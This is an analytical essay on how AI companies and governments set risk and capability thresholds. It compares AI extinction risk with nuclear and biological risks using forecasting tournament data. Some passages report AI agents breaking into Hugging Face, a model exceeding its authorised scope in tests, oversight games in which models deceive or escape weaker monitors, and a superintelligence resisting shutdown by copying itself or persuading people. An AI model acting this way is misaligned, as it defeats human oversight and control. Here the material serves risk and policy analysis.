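AI companies cannot measure the chance that their systems will cause a catastrophe, but they can test what the systems can do, and they base most of their limits on those tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to state when a severe risk would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues explain that the wording let the companies define that point by a system's abilities instead of by a probability of harm. Lawmakers have since required some companies to publish their limits, but have mostly let them choose how strict those limits are. None of these policies or laws sets a maximum acceptable chance of extinction.

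### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the company developing it must add safeguards or stop. The company tests a model before release to see whether it can, for example, break into a protected network or guide somebody through making a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must take precautions before releasing it, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft.

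OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because a model that capable could do serious damage before release.

How much harm a model does depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold accounts for all of this because it limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm.

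A company could use one kind of threshold to set the other, as in this invented example. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a group will attempt a major biological attack next year, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use the company's new model. Using the model would raise the attack's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The model therefore adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, to the chance of a successful attack next year.

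If the risk threshold is 1 in 10,000, the company needs safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse the model. Without any safeguards, a model that raised the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points would be exactly at the risk threshold, so the company should set its capability threshold at that increase.

Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect method. The company makes the uncertain calculation when it sets the threshold, and can then rely mainly on test results, which are more dependable, to decide whether to release a model. The calculation also helps make limits consistent. Without it, a company might accept far more expected deaths from hacking than from biological weapons because nobody had compared the two. It might also set some thresholds too strictly, because companies have tended to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster without asking how likely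 that is.

The inputs are hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Intelligence agencies know more than companies about who might attempt an attack, but less about what the companies' models can do. If the chance of an attempt in the example could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, the company might need anything from no safeguards to safeguards that stop 29 out of 30 attempts.

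Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still includes how to decide whether a risk is acceptable in its list of unsolved problems.

Whoever sets a risk threshold must also decide what it covers. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the debris, toxic gas and blast risks from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. An AI company that applied the same limit separately to biology, hacking and loss of control could meet it in all three areas while running a total risk about three times as high as the limit.

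### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. The table shows the three highest scores and Google DeepMind's.

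| Company | Harm described in its policy | Score for stating acceptable risk | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Specific catastrophes, such as fraud that causes widespread economic damage | 22% | None given |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% | None given |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage, from misuse only | 13% | None given |
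| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% | None given |

A usable limit on harm needs a probability as well as an amount. xAI's figure of 100 deaths has no probability attached, and almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to that many deaths. Depending on how strictly the figure is read, it would rule out almost all powerful models or none of them.

Almost no company described seeking advice from outsiders or the public about how much risk to take. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as only exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them. That is a serious gap, because many people who fear extinction from AI worry about misalignment in particular.

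The companies' commitments to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate were also weak. No company scored above 50 per cent for this, and xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances.

These grades measure what a company's policy says, and the company could be more or less careful than that in practice. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the most important finding doesn't depend on the grading, since anybody can check whether a policy states a probability.

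### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what already exists. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, and it would be unreasonable to blame an AI company for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that limits on such risks should usually apply to the increase. They want that increase stated in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

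Choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1 per cent without AI, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points. If companies compare each model with a world that already contains the earlier ones, ten models can each stay within the limit and together double the risk to 2 per cent.

Comparisons with competitors' models can loosen the limit further. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own adds almost no risk because criminals could use the other. Both may be right, even though the two models together may have added a great deal of risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might even count models they expect competitors to release, so that each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

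Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example at the level of risk before advanced AI existed. They would then have to divide the permitted increase among companies, which no company could do alone. For loss of control, the natural baseline is zero, because the risk doesn't exist without AI systems. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, unless a company counts its competitors' systems as part of the baseline.

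Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow such comparisons. Under the Anthropic policy they examined, from May 2025, the company might lower its requirements if a competitor developed dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so its promise might not apply if another company had already built such a model.

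### Anthropic drops its pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set required safeguards for different levels of model ability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not meet the requirements.

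Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for risk reports and outside reviews of them. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

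Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if responsible developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This argument is strongest if a careful company takes the place of a careless one. Suppose Anthropic's most advanced system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a competitor's would have a 10 per cent chance. If only one will be built, it is better for Anthropic to build it. But if both will be built and the risks are independent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), compared with 10 per cent if Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic could still reduce the total if its research made the competitor's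 system safer, or increase it if its progress made the competitor hurry.

The person who led the rewriting of the policy defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post says that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replied that the old text stated clearly when the company would pause, and that making an unconditional policy conditional was a massive change.

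The critic is right about the size of the change. But Anthropic's reply also exposes a weakness in the old pledge. Unlike a nuclear plant operator bound by a regulator's limit, the company could withdraw its pledge as soon as it became hard to keep.

Outsiders may learn more about the danger from the new risk reports than they did from the old thresholds. The roadmap is a weaker substitute, because its goals are tasks and not limits on risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of these goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on its data-retention policies. Both may be useful, but a company can complete such tasks while the risk from its models rises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, still has the appendix on competitors.

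### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company also paused some training for two weeks.

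OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

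The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's rules, under which the company can continue work on a "Critical" model but must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, first during development and then before release. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools and added protections against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

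The threshold therefore led OpenAI to take expensive precautions. But OpenAI decided for itself whether they were sufficient, and its framework contains no number that outsiders could check that decision against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. OpenAI had good reasons to do so after the Hugging Face attack, and the new rules may be stricter, but a limit set in advance is less useful if the company can rewrite it when a valuable model is nearly ready.

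Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product at its own expense.

Capability thresholds are limited because they don't measure how a model tends to behave, which was the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. A very capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer than a less capable one that doesn't, so a company also needs limits on how its models behave.

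### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "unacceptable risk" for a category of banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act's categories are not risk thresholds, because the law doesn't define them by the likelihood and severity of harm. An AI system could carry a substantial risk of extinction without falling into the "unacceptable risk" category.

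The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is only a first filter, because the amount of computing is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

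Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Each company that signs must define measurable levels for every systemic risk, based mainly on what its models can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company must justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Signatories submit their policies to the EU's AI Office, so an outside body can question their reasoning. But the Code doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

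California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law improves on a purely voluntary policy by making it riskier for a company to break a promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague policy is harder to violate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like the companies' definitions, this specifies an amount of harm but no maximum acceptable probability.

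New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. An independent auditor could find problems that a company had missed or ignored, but would need a standard to check against, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

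### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, says the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He bases this on an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, 2025). He repeated the figure of 1 in 100 million a year in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from dangers such as asteroids (PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

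Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century. If the risk is 10 per cent within a decade, as some safety researchers believe, AI is about 1 million to 10 million times too dangerous by his standard.

The meltdown limit Russell starts from is much stricter than the American guideline for core melts, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His next step is harder to defend, because he requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. An extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year means 80 expected deaths annually, which is 8,000 times what the British benchmark for industrial accidents allows at one site. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should therefore find Russell's limit too lenient.

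Copying other industries' limits can't settle the matter either, because those limits differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, the risk of such an accident is acceptable if it is below 1 in a million a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion a year.

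People who expect great benefits from AI object instead that Russell's limit is too strict, because it does not account for the possibility that AI could prevent many deaths. Charles Jones calculates that this benefit can justify a risk millions of times higher than Russell's limit. Russell could answer that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to accept it in exchange for that benefit.

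A practical objection to Russell's limit is that nobody could show that an advanced AI system met it. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. The chance of a mistake in the safety argument would also be far above the limit, as with particle colliders. For now, his limit would work much like a ban on systems that could plausibly cause extinction. He may not see this as a defect, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban.

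### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this the "Compton constant", after the limit attributed to Arthur Compton before the Trinity test. He told the Guardian that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about their systems (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, copied on News Sniffer). He estimates the probability at 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

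*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which introduced the term, does not give that estimate for real systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues had AI systems play simple games in which one tried to catch another that was deceiving it or trying to escape. They then estimated how often a weaker system could successfully supervise a much stronger one. At one gap in ability, supervision succeeded between 9 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the game.

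An estimate of 90 per cent for the real world would hold only if real supervision resembled the harder games, developers relied on it without other effective protections, and a failure meant a permanent loss of control. Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, acknowledge that their games were simplified and that they told the systems to behave deceptively. The experiments are a reason to doubt that weaker systems can reliably control stronger ones, but they can't support a figure as precise as 90 per cent.

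The proposal doesn't depend on that figure. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the risk by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety rules. Engels and colleagues note that the risk would also accumulate. If a new generation of AI appeared every year and each had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, people would probably lose control within seven years.

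However, the Compton constant estimates the risk but, unlike Compton's own figure, sets no limit on it. A company could calculate a risk of 10 per cent, publish it and continue the work. Independent experts would need to check the calculation, and somebody other than the company would need to decide how high a risk should stop the work.

### A limit on computing instead

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose a limit that doesn't require anyone to calculate the risk. They argue that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers, such as nuclear power.

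Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban anyone from using more than 10^24 calculations to train an AI system. Developers would need approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra rules begin. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing systems, but developers could not train larger ones until they had solved the safety problems.

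Inspectors could check compliance more easily than an estimate of extinction risk, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. But nobody knows how much computing power it would take to create a dangerous system, so this limit could be far too strict or not strict enough. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, could give governments new powers to abuse, and lacks political support.

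The limit would also weaken over time, because better methods let developers train a more capable system with the same amount of computing. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well. This restriction would be harder to enforce, since a few people can work on a new training method without a large data center.

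## AI, nuclear and biological risks judged by the same tests

The companies, regulators and funders who set limits on dangerous technologies use different methods, so their limits can't show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Comparing these dangers directly requires asking the same people similar questions about each. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics.

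### A tournament of forecasts

From June to October 2022, the participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The organisers asked the most serious biological questions in a separate survey and kept them out of the team discussions, in case participants came up with dangerous ideas.

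The table gives median forecasts for 2100. They come from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column gives Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Existential catastrophe: Ord |
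|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would leave almost nobody alive, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Some forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and would probably spare places such as isolated Pacific islands. Those more worried about AI argued that it could use many means and might need to succeed only once.

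These figures allow a rough check of the Center for AI Safety's claim that the risk from AI is "on scale with nuclear war". If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10 per cent of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' medians imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 (0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million), 37 million from nuclear weapons and 7 million from engineered pathogens. If such catastrophes typically killed more than about 1.1 billion people, as the famine models predict for large nuclear wars, expected deaths from nuclear weapons would exceed those from AI. The claim is therefore reasonable for expected deaths, but it understates the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from AI.

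The experts' figures are harder to compare because each row comes from different people: about 30 specialists in AI, 13 in nuclear weapons and seven in biology. Williams writes that every group ranked biological risks last, but the biology experts' median estimate for extinction is nearly twice that of the nuclear experts.

Ord puts the risk from AI 100 times above the risk from nuclear war, partly because he knows of no scientific account of how an all-out nuclear war could kill everyone. His figures also measure existential catastrophe, which AI might cause without killing anyone. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace.

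Ord found it unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen. Scientists had produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI systems had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. Ord gave no new numbers because he had usually rounded his original ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

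### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. But predicting opinions is different from predicting events, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict one another.

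The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

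This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the danger, because one of the main disagreements was about whether advanced AI would arrive soon enough to matter. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because not everyone answered this survey.)

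However, the results so far don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Experts were also more pessimistic in another study, *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, where they put the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent and superforecasters put it at 1 per cent.

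How the question is asked may affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they had to answer in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and an employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because the superforecasters were used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed a view.

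A forecaster's ranking of the dangers is probably more reliable than the percentages they give. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement between forecasters may come from general pessimism or from how people use very small numbers. Both raise or lower all of a person's estimates together, which affects the ranking less. Beard and colleagues found no single best way to estimate such risks, but recommended wider use of structured methods for collecting expert judgements. They also found that researchers often repeated weak estimates when better ones existed.

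### The four technologies side by side

The table below adds nuclear reactors, which the organisers left out because their experts did not think a reactor accident could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. Where a row gives two percentages, they are the superforecasters' and experts' median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100.

| Technology | Estimated probability and its basis | Worst credible outcome | Evidence that extinction is possible | Benefits | Who bears the risk and who consented | Reversibility | Who sets the limit |
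|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% and 3%; judgement | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Arguments, and evidence for some early steps | Possibly much faster growth and longer lives | Everyone; no general consent | People can switch off today's systems, but perhaps not future ones | Mostly the companies |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% and 0.55%; judgement, with near misses as evidence | Billions of deaths, mostly from famine | Weak; no study shows how all the survivors would die | Possibly fewer large wars | Everyone, including neutral countries; most had no say | Governments can dismantle weapons but can't undo a war | Nuclear-armed governments, which have published none |
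| Reactors | No estimate for extinction; about one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years | Thousands of deaths and a contaminated region | None | Electricity, probably with fewer deaths than coal | Mostly the surrounding region; some consent through elections and inquiries | Operators can close a plant, but contamination can last for decades | National regulators |
| Engineered organisms | 0.01% and 1%; judgement, with laboratory accidents as evidence | More than a billion deaths; possibly extinction from mirror bacteria | Partial; experiments support some steps | Vaccines and drugs; the value of the riskiest experiments is in dispute | Everyone; only laboratory staff chose it | Scientists can stop the work but may be unable to recall a release | Funders and governments |

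Reactors are the least dangerous of the four but have the most precise limits. Societies have set numerical limits where they could measure the risk and enforce a limit, so the lack of one for AI is not evidence that the danger is small.

### How AI fares under each test

The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk, spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, are about 1 in 20,000 a year for AI, 1 in 100,000 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 800,000 for engineered pathogens. All three are far above the fixed limits people have proposed for extinction risk. Stuart Russell's limit is 1 in 100 million a year, the asteroid test's is about 1 in a billion, and the British benchmark for industrial accidents implies a limit of 1 in 800 billion. AI would meet Russell's limit, the least strict of the three, only if the superforecasters' estimate were about 5,000 times too high.

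The British limit on the risk to an individual member of the public is much looser, at 1 in 10,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI is within this limit, but the experts' estimate, about 1 in 2,600 a year, exceeds it. No AI company could show that it met either limit.

The risk from AI also fails the requirement that risk be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, if worthwhile precautions remain. Most of the tournament's participants seem to have thought that they do. When participants divided an imaginary extra 10,000 dollars, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI as short of money.

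Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens do little better than AI. Russia and the United States could keep their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts. Ord recommends filtering the air in shared buildings and killing germs with ultraviolet light, which would help against viruses nobody has yet identified. Nuclear reactors come closest to passing, because regulators enforce the duty to reduce risk.

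A cost-benefit test is more favourable to AI. In Charles Jones's model, the strictest limit on a one-off risk of extinction is 1.9 per cent, so the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is easily acceptable. The experts' estimate of 3 per cent is acceptable under some of his assumptions and too high under others. But nobody knows whether AI will bring the growth that the model assumes, or whether everybody will share it, so the test is inconclusive for AI so far. It is also inconclusive for nuclear deterrence, for a similar reason. Nuclear reactors pass more clearly, since the alternative has often been coal.

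The case for a precautionary ban is stronger for mirror bacteria than for AI systems far more capable than people, unless those systems are much more likely to cause a disaster. Giving up such systems could mean losing valuable medicines, and each country would have to trust its rivals to give them up too. A ban on all AI would be even harder to defend, because most existing uses could not cause a global catastrophe.

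Whether AI risk is acceptable when compared with risks people already bear depends on the measure. The superforecasters estimated that AI is less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe but more likely to cause extinction.

People may also tolerate the older risk only because it is familiar. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026). He gave the example of people who think flying is more dangerous than driving because they drive more often. He said AI causes great concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it.

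Hammitt's point may mean that people worry too much about AI or, equally, that they worry too little about nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will always work. If so, nuclear risk is a poor standard for deciding how much AI risk to accept.

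AI fails the test of consent, but nuclear weapons and dangerous virus experiments fail it too, so this test can't rank them.

### How AI changes the biological and nuclear risks

AI could contribute to a pandemic or a nuclear war, so anyone who adds up separate estimates for each danger may count such a disaster twice or leave it out. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural hazards add up to less than half that. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and some forecasters may also have considered causes that the tournament didn't list.

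The biology experts' answers don't fit together well either. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10 per cent of humanity by 2100. The later date and laboratory accidents may explain part of the mismatch. Williams suggests that the experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

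Ord describes a simpler way for AI to raise the risk. Very few people want to start a pandemic, but the chance that one of them can do so grows with the number of people who have the skills. Suppose 10,000 people could make a pandemic virus and each has a 1 in a million chance of trying in a given year. The yearly chance of an attempt is then about 1 per cent. If AI raised the number of people with the ability to 100,000, the chance would rise to nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and most of the newly skilled people might still lack the materials.

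Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner would ask the right questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how much such models help novices in a real laboratory. The trial had 153 participants and was the largest public one of its kind.

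The trial can't show how dangerous current systems are, because it used models from mid-2025 and there seems to be no comparable trial of the stronger models released since. A trial of this size could also miss an important effect. If 5 per cent of 76 unaided novices completed a difficult task and AI doubled that rate, the two groups would differ by only about four people, which could easily happen by chance.

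Some people with the necessary training may already be trying to use AI for dangerous work. Broad and Metz report that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could lead to biological weapons. AI also helps defenders, since it can speed up the search for vaccines and drugs, but nobody has measured whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

AI might raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system controlled a weapon. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A government might also attack early if it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, for example by using AI to find the government's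 missile submarines.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power could take. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make governments quick to launch in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. But they also see reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. AI could even reduce the risk of war by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements.

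If a race for AI raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 to 5 per cent, from the superforecasters' estimate of 4 per cent, it would add at least 8 million expected deaths. An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would leave out almost all of these deaths.

### Whether AI or a virus is the greater worry

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, finds it easy to choose between worrying about an AI system or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions of people. "The worry is the virus," he told Broad and Metz. He thinks systems that could resist being shut down are still "very far away".

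For the next few years, the evidence favours Etzioni. Viruses have repeatedly killed millions of people and AI never has. Ord puts the deaths from Covid-19 above 25 million and says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it came from a laboratory. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters gave a 0.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2030, and a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by then.

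The AI question required ten times as many deaths, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The same tenfold increase lowered the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens by 2100 only from 4 to 0.8 per cent. But they thought AI was more likely than engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and far more likely to cause extinction. Etzioni can therefore be right about the present even if AI is the greater long-term danger.

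The main reason for ranking AI first is that it could act against people's attempts to correct it. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine but can't plan ahead, and a warhead does nothing to stop people dismantling it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might avoid being switched off by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to keep it running. Quarantine and remote refuges help some people survive other disasters, but a superintelligence could look for ways around them.

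This argument is a reason to think a hostile or indifferent superintelligence would be worse than a virus, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with people's. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when these fears took hold there among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event to fit a story more than a decade old.

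Korman's criticism could explain some of the experts' high estimates. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meeting, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. But the superforecasters, only 9 per cent of whom had attended one, also thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.
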